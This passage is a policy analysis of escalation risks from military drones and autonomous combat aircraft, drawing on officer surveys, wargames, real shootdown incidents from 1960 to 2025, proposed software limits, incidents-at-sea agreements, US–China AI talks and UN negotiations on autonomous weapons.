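A death clearly matters to the officers, but it doesn't fully explain the difference in their responses. Members of the public were much more willing to use the military after a pilot was rescued than after a drone was lost, even though nobody died in either case. The officers' answers show the same pattern, but each of the last three rows covers only 19 officers, so the airstrike figures there represent five, six and four people. A later survey of 158 officers, which Lin-Greenberg reports in the article, also found milder responses to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft whose pilot survived.

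Even so, one in five officers wanted to bomb the missile site over the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. That rate is lower than in the other rows, but it suggests that uncrewed patrols still carry a risk of war.

The experiments also stopped at the first response, before Katunia could answer, so they measured retaliation but not whether it would have escalated. All the players were preparing advice for an American commander, and a president might weigh the same facts differently. Air Force Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more* (2019) asks whether Chinese or Russian officers would respond in the same way, and notes that domestic politics would matter a great deal. The Chinese Communist Party, for instance, manages China's media, so it may be able to play down an incident or inflame the public over one.

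### What governments did after real losses

Two real incidents in 2015 come closest to repeating the experiment. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had entered its airspace. Russia denied losing an aircraft and took no visible action. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and its pilot died. Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and a Turkish supply convoy in Syria, and imposed sanctions on Turkey.

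Both incidents involved the same two governments, which rules out many other explanations for the difference in Russia's response. But Moscow could disown a drone much more easily than a jet with a dead pilot. The jet was also Russia's second loss to Turkey in two months, so its leaders may have had less patience. The incidents fit the hypothesis, but they don't prove that the pilot's death accounts for the whole difference.

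On 20 June 2019 an Iranian missile destroyed a US Navy RQ-4, a large surveillance drone worth about $130 million. President Trump approved airstrikes on Iran and then cancelled them, by his own account ten minutes before they were due. The United States responded with a cyberattack instead. Trump said that an expected 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. He had earlier said that a crew on board would have made "a big, big difference".

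The World's *ladder theory part i* (2022) concludes that the loss of the RQ-4 did not start a broader war ultimately because the aircraft was a drone. Trump's own words are good evidence that this mattered, but other factors may also have held him back. He had campaigned against wars in the Middle East, and the US and Iran disagreed about whose airspace the drone had been in. He stopped the strike with minutes to spare, and might not have stopped it on another day. The case therefore supports the view that losing a drone provokes less retaliation than losing a pilot, but it also shows that the loss of a drone can bring a government close to an attack.

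On 14 March 2023, Russian jets dumped fuel on a US MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea. A Russian fighter then hit the drone, which was lost. The United States summoned the Russian ambassador, published video from the drone and continued its surveillance flights. The absence of a crew probably made this restrained response easier. But the United States was also trying to avoid a direct war with Russia, a nuclear power that was fighting in Ukraine, and the collision may have been unintentional.

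The Russian pilots may also have taken more risks because the American aircraft had no crew. CNAS's *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024) notes that their manoeuvres would have breached a US–Russian agreement on incidents at sea if anyone had been aboard.

In October 2023 an American F-16 shot down an armed Turkish drone in north-eastern Syria after it came within about half a kilometre of US troops. Turkey continued its campaign against Kurdish forces but didn't retaliate against the Americans. The two countries are NATO allies with a military channel for preventing clashes, and their defence ministers spoke the same day. The alliance could explain Turkey's restraint just as well as the absence of a pilot could.

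In September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland during an attack on Ukraine, and Polish and allied aircraft shot some of them down. Russia denied that it had intended to hit Poland and didn't retaliate for the losses. But these were mostly cheap drones that Russia never expected to get back, so their loss is weak evidence about how a state would react to losing a fighter-sized jet. Poland was the country under pressure to respond, and it called for consultations with its NATO allies. NATO then strengthened its air defences in the region.

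The Polish case shows that the hypothesis covers only the side that loses the drone and leaves out the side whose airspace it enters. Israel escalated in response to an intrusion when it bombed an Iranian drone's base in February 2018, and the lack of a crew aboard the drone did little to prevent that.

The death of a crew doesn't always lead to an attack either. North Korea shot down a US reconnaissance plane in 1969 and killed 31 Americans. The United States sent a large force to the area but didn't strike. Lin-Greenberg finds that in most Cold War shootdowns of crewed American aircraft outside combat zones, escalation went no further than strongly worded diplomatic messages. Crewed and uncrewed losses therefore differ in how likely they are to provoke retaliation, and a handful of famous cases isn't enough to measure that difference.

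### More incidents, each less dangerous

The main worry about restraint is that states will learn to count on it. A government that expects to lose only a machine may send more flights into disputed airspace, and a rival that expects little retaliation may shoot more of them down. Lin-Greenberg tested for both effects and found them among military officers.

He first asked officers whether they would attack a rival's chemical weapons plant if the mission had a moderate chance of success and there was an even chance that the rival would attack the American force. Of those told that the mission would use drones, 63% would launch it, compared with 31% for a crewed bomber and 8% for ground troops. The type of force made no significant difference to the public's answers.

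Next, he described an armed aircraft approaching a coalition base without answering the radio. About 51% of officers thought it appropriate to shoot down a drone, but only 10% would shoot down a crewed jet. In a wargame he ran on the same question, teams facing a crewed jet looked for innocent explanations, such as that the pilot was lost, defecting or unable to use the radio. Teams facing a drone were quicker to assume an attack, although both aircraft were armed and on the same course.

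Real cases show the same tendencies. In 2017 Pakistan shot down an Iranian drone deep inside Pakistani airspace, though it had not shot down crewed Iranian aircraft that crossed the border earlier. During the RQ-4 incident, an Iranian commander said his forces had spared a crewed American aircraft nearby. After the Soviet Union shot down Francis Gary Powers's U-2 in 1960, the United States stopped flying over Soviet territory, but it continued to send drones over China after losing several.

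An invented example shows how greater frequency can outweigh restraint. Suppose that crewed patrols lead to ten incidents and each has a 10% chance of escalating. Uncrewed patrols lead to 40 incidents, but each has only a 4% chance. If the incidents are independent, the results are:

| Aircraft | Incidents | Chance that each escalates | Expected escalations | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
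| Crewed | 10 | 10% | 1.0 | 65% |
| Uncrewed | 40 | 4% | 1.6 | 80% |

Each uncrewed incident is less than half as likely to escalate, but the uncrewed patrols produce more escalations because they have more incidents. The two policies would produce the same expected number of escalations if there were 25 uncrewed incidents. The total also depends on whether drones replace crewed flights or add to them. If ten uncrewed incidents replaced the ten crewed ones, the expected number of escalations would fall from 1.0 to 0.4. If the air force kept its crewed patrols and added the drones, it would rise to 2.6.

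An escalation that begins with a pilot's death may also be more severe than one that begins with the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. If it does more than 1.6 times as much harm on average, the ten crewed incidents still cause more expected harm in this example. Deaths in the shootdowns themselves would also count against crewed patrols, even if no escalation followed.

The officers' survey answers give a rough idea of how much more often shootdowns could happen with drones. The officers were about twice as willing to launch the attack with drones as with a bomber, and five times as willing to shoot down an intruding drone as an intruding jet. If both ratios held in the same dispute, there would be about ten times as many shootdowns with drones as with crewed aircraft. An airstrike in return was a little over a third as likely after the loss of a drone as after a pilot's death, so there would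 still be almost four times as many airstrikes. The three questions described different situations and only small groups of Americans answered them, so this is not a forecast, but it shows that the increase in incidents could plausibly cancel out the restraint after each loss.

In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) continues to argue that drone operations are less likely to grow into broader conflicts than similar crewed ones. According to the MIT Security Studies Program's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he thinks that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", meaning that states can clash at a level less serious than the loss of a crew. That gives leaders a way to show displeasure without killing anyone. It also lets them take hostile action when they would otherwise have done nothing, so the total number of broader conflicts could rise even if each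 operation is less likely to cause one.

The chance of escalation per incident may not stay at 4%. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated shootdowns could provoke a harsher response, particularly if a state is running out of drones. If the chance rose to 6% for the last 20 of 40 incidents, the expected number of escalations would be 2.0 instead of 1.6.

### Armed jets beside crewed fighters

The American aircraft lost in the wargame and the surveys were all unarmed and on reconnaissance missions, unlike a CCA carrying missiles beside a crewed fighter. The results apply most directly when a foreign jet shoots down a CCA that is patrolling alone, far from any people.

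If a foreign pilot fires at a CCA flying a few kilometres from an American F-22, the F-22 pilot sees a missile coming towards the formation and may not know which aircraft it will hit. The F-22 pilot might shoot back in self-defence before any government can show restraint, much as an F-16 pilot destroyed a friendly Patriot radar in 2003.

The restraint in the experiments also depended on drones flying instead of crewed aircraft, and commanders may prefer to send both. One team that lost a drone in the wargame planned to have fighters escort the next one. Air Force Times reported that when teams could choose between a B-2 bomber and a similar uncrewed aircraft, some chose the B-2 because it showed "skin in the game", and many asked to send both. RAND's wargame likewise suggested that crewed systems may deter better, but an attack on a mixed formation would endanger its crew.

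Losing a CCA would also matter more than losing a Predator, which players described as mostly disposable. One joked that Katunia was helping to retire old drones. A CCA might be carrying missiles that the fighter beside it was relying on. An air force that lost 15 of its 150 CCAs in a month would have a practical motive to retaliate, which should be weak under the hypothesis. It might then attack the air bases or missile sites responsible to protect the rest of its fleet.

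Weapons also change how the other side sees the aircraft. Lin-Greenberg expects that states may act more aggressively against armed drones, and that they may not be able to distinguish armed drones from unarmed ones on radar. They might even mistake a drone mission, such as the earlier example of four armed CCAs flying ahead of a patrol, for the start of an offensive and attack first.

Remotely piloted aircraft at least have an operator who can answer a radio call or turn back. A fighter pilot on one team facing an intruding drone pointed out that warning shots have little effect when nobody is on board to see them. The team planned to intercept the drone and then shoot it down, with no step in between. An autonomous jet could be designed to recognise a warning, but a foreign pilot would have little reason to give one without knowing that.

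The results could reverse if the CCA fires first. If it kills a foreign pilot, the fact that no American was in danger won't make the pilot's government any less angry. Judging by the survey, in which 57% of officers wanted an airstrike after a pilot's death, the response could be severe. If the United States blamed the software, the other government would have to decide whether to believe that explanation. None of these experiments tested that decision, because in the shootdown scenario the state that shot down the aircraft always seemed to have done so deliberately.

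Researchers could test it by varying the attacker as well as the victim. Each team would read that its country had lost either a crewed or an uncrewed jet, and that either a pilot or an autonomous aircraft had fired. The rival government would tell every team that nobody had ordered the attack. If teams retaliated less when software had fired, an honest explanation might calm a real crisis. If they retaliated more, perhaps because they blamed the rival for sending out a machine it couldn't control, the restraint seen in the drone experiments would be a poor guide to how a government would respond to a CCA that fired first.

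## What limits and agreements could keep an encounter from spreading?

Governments have often held back after losing a drone, but only after the aircraft have clashed. An air force can act earlier, without anyone else's consent, by building limits into its own jets before take-off. Changing how the other side's jets behave requires an agreement, which is slower to reach and harder to check.

### Limits one air force can set alone

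| Limit | Step of the encounter it interrupts | Main cost in combat |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded area and time | Detection and approach | Less coverage, and no pursuit beyond the line |
| A person releases weapons | The first shot | Slower fire, and dependence on a radio link |
| Defensive-only setting | The reply to a threatening manoeuvre | A worse position if the opponent attacks |
| Safe response to a lost link | Whatever the jet would do unsupervised | The enemy can disable a patrol by jamming |
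| Automatic pause | Later shots, and the spread to other patrols | Free time for an enemy who meant to attack |

A boundary works only if the jet can turn before reaching it. A jet flying at 250 metres a second and turning at six degrees a second needs about 2.4 kilometres to turn away from a line straight ahead. If the software fails to turn the jet and the operator takes 30 seconds to step in, the jet flies another 7.5 kilometres. The limit in the software should therefore lie about ten kilometres inside the real one. In a patrol area 40 kilometres square, a ten-kilometre margin on every side leaves the jet a quarter of the area to fly in. Its radar may still cover the rest, but the jet can't chase anything there.

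Approvals to fire can have time limits too. Two jets closing at 500 metres a second come 15 kilometres nearer in 30 seconds, and the target may have turned away since the operator approved the shot. If the approval expires after ten seconds, the jet can't fire on information older than that. But it may lose a good shot if the link drops before the operator can renew the approval.

Requiring a person to authorise weapons release doesn't stop the manoeuvres that lead up to a shot, and it takes time. If an enemy missile is 40 seconds away, an operator who needs 30 seconds to decide on a reply has ten seconds left to carry it out. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), by the naval analyst Tom Shugart, predicts that neither the United States nor China would accept such handicaps for long in a major war. Each would try to disrupt the other's communications, and both would probably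 drop their limits on lethal autonomy. This is plausible, but it matters less in a first peacetime clash, when losing a jet is usually better than starting a war.

A defensive-only setting lowers A's multiplier in the earlier model of two sides responding to each other. If B answers each action with one 1.2 times as intense, the exchange fades as long as A's multiplier stays below about 0.83. If B's multiplier is 1.5, A's has to stay below about 0.67. A's designers don't know B's multiplier, so they would have to choose a cautious setting and accept that the jet will often give way. Turning away also points the jet's radar and missiles away from the opponent.

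"Defensive" also needs a precise definition. A jet allowed to shoot any aircraft about to attack it still has to judge hostile intent, which software may do badly. A stricter setting would allow retreat and decoys but not firing missiles at other aircraft. Even jamming may not qualify as defensive, because the other side could mistake it for the start of an attack.

When its link fails, a CCA could follow a fixed routine, as an MQ-9 does. It would lock its weapons, stop approaching foreign aircraft and fly home by a route its crew chose beforehand. An enemy could then send it home by jamming the link, or learn the route and wait there. The air force would give up less if the aircraft stayed on patrol with its weapons locked, because it would lose the use of the missiles but keep the sensors. The aircraft could also broadcast that it had lost its link. US air traffic control already has a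 transponder code, 7400, for uncrewed aircraft in that situation.

An automatic pause would work somewhat like a market circuit breaker. After one jet fires or comes under fire, every other CCA in the region would hold fire and move back for, say, ten minutes, unless a commander cancelled the pause. This addresses the danger that the same pair of programs will clash in five places in one afternoon. Suppose that the first shot is a mistake with probability *p*. If it was a mistake, pausing avoids a loss of 100. If it began a deliberate attack, pausing costs *L*. The pause is worthwhile if

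100 × *p* > *L* × (1 − *p*)

If *L* is 10, the pause is worthwhile whenever *p* is above about 9%. If *L* is 100, because the enemy could destroy much of the fleet in ten minutes, *p* has to be above 50%. These values are invented, but they illustrate why a pause suits a quiet patrol better than a crisis in which both fleets are within range. Somebody would have to decide when to switch the pause off, and they would have to decide during a crisis.

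### A pilot or a command centre

Someone has to enforce these limits. CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center?*, by Benjamin Jensen and three US colonels, asks whether CCAs should take orders from a nearby pilot or from a command centre that directs the whole air campaign. It compares the two in three fictional campaigns against an equally strong opponent. Pilots do better when the situation changes quickly, as in fighter sweeps (flights that look for enemy aircraft to destroy). A command centre does better when many forces have to act together, as in air defence and most attacks on supply lines. In close air support of ground troops, a controller on the ground takes the pilot's role.

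The study is about winning a war, so its implications for escalation have to be inferred. In one example, two F-35s lead four CCAs each and find more enemy aircraft than expected. The flight leader sends the CCAs to jam and harass the enemy patrol while the crewed jets pull back to regroup. That order protects the pilots in wartime, but in a peacetime standoff it would send eight uncrewed jets towards a foreign patrol just as the person in charge moved away.

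CSIS suggests loading prepared missions that a pilot can assign quickly. An air force could then set limits simply by leaving "jam and harass" off the list for peacetime flights. Pilots would lose some flexibility, but they wouldn't have to remember a ban while watching a foreign jet approach.

A peacetime patrol over a disputed sea is more like air defence than a fighter sweep, and this favours control from the command centre. Staff there can see several patrols at once and could notice that two have gone wrong in the same way. They are also out of danger, so they have no need to fire in self-defence. But they depend on long-range links, so the lost-link rule would take effect more often. A pilot flying nearby may keep a short-range link through jamming and can watch how the foreign aircraft moves, but may be too busy to send many commands.

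| Limit | With a pilot in charge | With a command centre in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded area | The pilot may want to follow a target across the line | Staff can watch the boundary for every patrol |
| Weapons release | A better view, but personal danger and little time | A wider picture, but more delay |
| Defensive-only setting | Hard to keep if a crewed jet comes under threat | Easier when no crew is nearby |
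| Lost link | Less frequent at short range | More frequent |
| Automatic pause | Can stop one formation | Can stop all patrols that it can still reach |

Switching control between operators may be riskier than leaving it with either one. In another CSIS example, a command centre reassigns CCAs from a fighter sweep to protect a valuable aircraft hundreds of miles away. If this happened during a tense encounter, the new operator would take over an approach that someone else had begun. An air force could forbid such handovers while a foreign aircraft is nearby, but it would then react more slowly elsewhere.

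### How the incidents agreements work

None of these measures restrains B's jet. The usual model for restraining both sides is the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972, which followed years of harassment and collisions between the two navies. It regulated how their ships and aircraft behaved near each other on and over the high seas, without limiting how many either side could have.

Ships had to keep clear of each other and stay out of each other's formations. They could not simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at passing ships. Aircraft commanders had to use "the greatest caution and prudence" when approaching the other side's ships and aircraft, and could not simulate attacks on them or perform aerobatics over ships. Each side also agreed to warn of dangerous activities at sea, usually three to five days ahead.

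Under the agreement, the navies also exchanged information about incidents through their attachés, and delegations met every year to review them. Experienced officers could therefore settle complaints about dangerous manoeuvres without a public dispute between governments. CNAS credits the agreement with making collisions and near-collisions fewer and less severe, though Soviet warships were still shouldering American ships aside in the 1980s.

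In 2014 the United States and China agreed on rules for encounters between their ships, and in 2015 they added rules for aircraft. Aircrews are to keep a safe distance, communicate by radio and avoid manoeuvres that endanger the other aircraft. The rules build on existing ones, including the international collision regulations and the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which Pacific navies adopted in 2014. Their record is mixed, and CNAS reports that Chinese warships have come dangerously close to American ships several times despite the rules.

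These rules cover uncrewed aircraft poorly. The 1972 agreement defines an aircraft as a *manned* military craft, so it didn't cover the Russian manoeuvres before the Black Sea collision. Read literally, it neither protects an uncrewed jet from harassment nor bars it from harassing others. The code for unplanned encounters does mention uncrewed aircraft, but CNAS thinks it would need updating for fully autonomous ones.

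Changing the definition would be easier than turning "caution and prudence" into rules for software. An officer can interpret that phrase, but a programmer needs something like a minimum distance, a maximum closing speed and a list of radar modes to avoid. Negotiated limits would give B's designers one convention they now lack, and B's software could then recognise an approach within those limits as routine.

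### Proposals for machines

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in a 2021 CNAS report, *AI and International Stability*. It would apply the approach of the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement to autonomous military systems, particularly at sea and in the air. Its main attraction is that rivals can agree on how their aircraft should behave without giving them up. The report also discussed marking autonomous systems and declaring some areas off limits to them.

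Shugart's 2024 report turns the approach into a plan for the United States and China over the following five to 15 years. He prefers rules of behaviour to a ban because autonomy in most aircraft comes from software, and outsiders can't tell an autonomous jet from a remotely piloted one. The plan has three stages, so that a refusal at one stage doesn't undo the earlier ones.

The United States would begin by declaring its own rules for uncrewed systems, together with allies and partners such as Japan, Australia and the Philippines. It would then negotiate small amendments to its existing agreements with China. A fuller agreement would follow, with these main provisions:

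- Uncrewed aircraft would have working radio frequencies on which crewed aircraft could contact them, where feasible.
- Neither side would blind the other's navigation and collision-avoidance sensors, or its control and communication systems.
- Both sides would fly uncrewed aircraft in ways that minimise hazards to other aircraft.
- No uncrewed ship, aircraft or submarine would carry nuclear weapons.
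- Either side could suspend the measures for as long as it needed, except for the nuclear ones.

The report also recommends standard signals, a way to show that an operator has lost control, and possible exclusion zones for armed uncrewed systems. A shared radio frequency would help most in the encounter between A and B, because a foreign pilot could ask the uncrewed jet's operator to turn it away and get an answer. It would help less if both aircraft were uncrewed, unless designers also agreed on a digital message that both programs could process.

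The exclusion zones would be the hardest provision to negotiate. An incident is most likely near China, and CNAS expects that China would often consider the location its own waters or airspace while the United States considered it international. Either government might see a line separating armed jets as a concession in that dispute. Negotiators could state that the line does not affect territorial claims, but both governments would still have to give up patrols they use to assert those claims.

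The right to suspend the rules makes the plan easier to accept, because a government can sign without fearing that they will restrict it in a war. But it also makes the plan weaker when it is most needed. If a government gave notice of suspension during a crisis, the other side could take it as a warning to keep its distance or as proof that an attack was coming.

CNAS tested its proposed measures in a tabletop exercise about a hypothetical crisis. It concluded that one or both sides might set the measures aside once a crisis was fully under way, partly because uncrewed systems give leaders a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder, an idea close to Lin-Greenberg's new rungs. Like RAND's game, the exercise can show that a measure might fail but not how often. CNAS thinks the measures would help most in ordinary times, when they could prevent the incident that starts a crisis.

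### The US–China channel

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI accidents, though not specifically those involving aircraft. They held their first formal talks on AI risks in Switzerland in 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, said Beijing tends to see any American proposal for limits as "a trap". Even so, both sides agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

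On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, on two unsettled questions: whether the text defines an "incident", and who staffs each end of the channel.

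The planned US-China channel for AI incidents will be useful after a clash between aircraft only if it covers that kind of incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo expects the typical trigger to be an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. A patrol jet that fires after misidentifying a target fits none of these descriptions, though a quick and credible explanation would be at least as necessary.

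Triolo adds that both governments would need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report incidents, and then a shared threshold for notifying each other. Domestic reporting should be easier for aircraft, since an air force already knows when it has lost a jet. The governments would still have to negotiate the threshold. If the channel covered only shots, they wouldn't use it to report the close approaches that might warn them of a problem.

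A hotline is also too slow for the encounter itself, which may last two minutes. It is more useful in the hours afterwards, when leaders decide whether to send more aircraft. CNAS found in 2024 that China seemed to treat military links as a reward for good American behaviour and to withhold them when relations were poor. If China treats the new channel the same way, it may not answer when a call is most needed.

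The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The state-run newspaper Global Times reports a broader statement by Xi that AI must always remain under human control (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

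Neither phrase clearly restricts a CCA. One missile from a patrol jet may not count as a major military action. Bessent also stated the rule as "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A commander who orders a patrol has arguably met that condition, even if the jet later fires by itself. The statement would do more to prevent a flash war if it applied to each use of a weapon, but neither government has announced such a rule.

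### The UN talks

The wider effort to regulate autonomous weapons is taking place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members held a review conference in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until early on 21 November. Farge (2026) reported in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* that about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

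The convention's 128 parties act by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed opening negotiations but failed. Members agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord over two years. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), a group of government experts will develop the text and recommend whether it should be binding.

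The experts now have to produce a text, not just hold another round of discussion. They have a starting point, since Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that the group had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument, though not on its legal status. But the states that opposed binding rules can still block them in 2028. Some observers and former officers would therefore move the work outside the convention, where supporters could adopt a treaty without the main military powers. Such a treaty might influence those powers over time, but it wouldn't apply to the American or Chinese jet in the encounter.

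The likely terms of a treaty also fit the problem poorly. The International Committee of the Red Cross, whose main concern is civilians, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A CCA that needs a person's approval for every shot isn't an autonomous weapon in the usual sense, so its software could make a provocative turn without breaking such a treaty. A jet allowed to fire by itself at other uncrewed aircraft doesn't directly target people, so the treaty would prohibit it only if it was found to be unpredictable, and would otherwise just restrict it.

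### Checking what software will do

Critics can object to any agreement on autonomous aircraft because a government can change a setting in seconds and hide the change indefinitely. CNAS accepts this and distinguishes what a rival could check from what it probably couldn't.

| Possible to check | Hard or impossible to check |
|---|---|
| Position, speed and altitude of aircraft in view | Whether software or a remote pilot is flying |
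| Visible weapons on some aircraft | The rules for using force in an emergency |
| Lights and markings | How a government would react to losing the aircraft |
| Radio warnings and broadcast position data | Who owns or operates the aircraft |

One approach is to write agreements around behaviour that the other side can observe. A rule that uncrewed jets stay ten kilometres from foreign aircraft works the same way whether a person or software is flying, and both sides' radars can record a breach. This approach works well for routine behaviour, but limits on weapons would be harder to verify. Visual inspection might reveal missiles carried outside a YFQ-44A, but not those inside a YFQ-42A's weapons bay. An air force that wants its jets to be hard to find will also be reluctant to let them broadcast their position.

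Like a clean test record, a series of encounters in which a jet kept to the agreed limits would only partly reassure a rival, and only while the jet's software stayed the same. The jet could also have a crisis mode that it never uses on ordinary patrols. Its past behaviour is therefore much better evidence of how it will act on a routine patrol than at the start of a crisis.

### Ambiguity and known restraint

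An air force may not want its rival to be confident about how its aircraft will respond. If China can't predict what an American jet will do, it may keep its distance, and the Chinese text that Sacks cites also argues for uncertainty. CNAS adds that China tends to want trust before verification, while Western governments tend to use verification to build trust. China also suspects that inspections favour the stronger side. An expert told CNAS that a pledge to keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed platforms might conflict with the Pentagon's policy of not discussing which ships and aircraft carry them.

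A state can publish its rules for peacetime conduct while keeping its combat tactics secret. Announcing that a jet on patrol will turn away at ten kilometres reveals little about how it would fight, provided the software keeps patrol settings separate from combat tactics. Ambiguity is also least useful when both aircraft are autonomous, because a program feels no fear and will do whatever its designers chose for an unknown case, which could be to attack.

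A rival could also exploit restraint it knows about. If A's jet always turns away at ten kilometres, B can repeatedly push it out of the area by flying towards it. CNAS notes that a rival may provoke an uncrewed aircraft to learn how its makers have programmed it. B could observe enough reactions in peacetime to plan an ambush.

But even if A limits what its jet can do, its government can still protest, send a ship or put a crewed patrol in the same place the next day, after people have had time to choose among these responses. A can also publish what its jet will never do, such as fire first, without revealing which way it will turn. The limit puts A at a disadvantage if B keeps up the pressure for months, so it needs regular review and a commander who can change it.

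Agreements can even make a crisis worse. CNAS warns that a government might use the other side's breach to justify escalating. With autonomous aircraft, a software fault could cause a breach that nobody ordered, so there is reason to copy the 1972 agreement's complaints routine as well as its rules of behaviour. An agreement could require each side to report its own breaches within a day, before the other side has decided how to interpret them.

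Agreements may make a clash less deadly, even though they can't stop a government that has decided to break them. India and China had agreed to limit their forces along their disputed border, but their troops still fought deadly clashes there from 2020. CNAS thinks the agreements may have kept the death toll down, because the soldiers fought with fists and clubs instead of guns. The equivalent in the air would be a zone that armed uncrewed jets stay out of. A rival could still harass or destroy an unarmed drone there, but the drone could not fire back.
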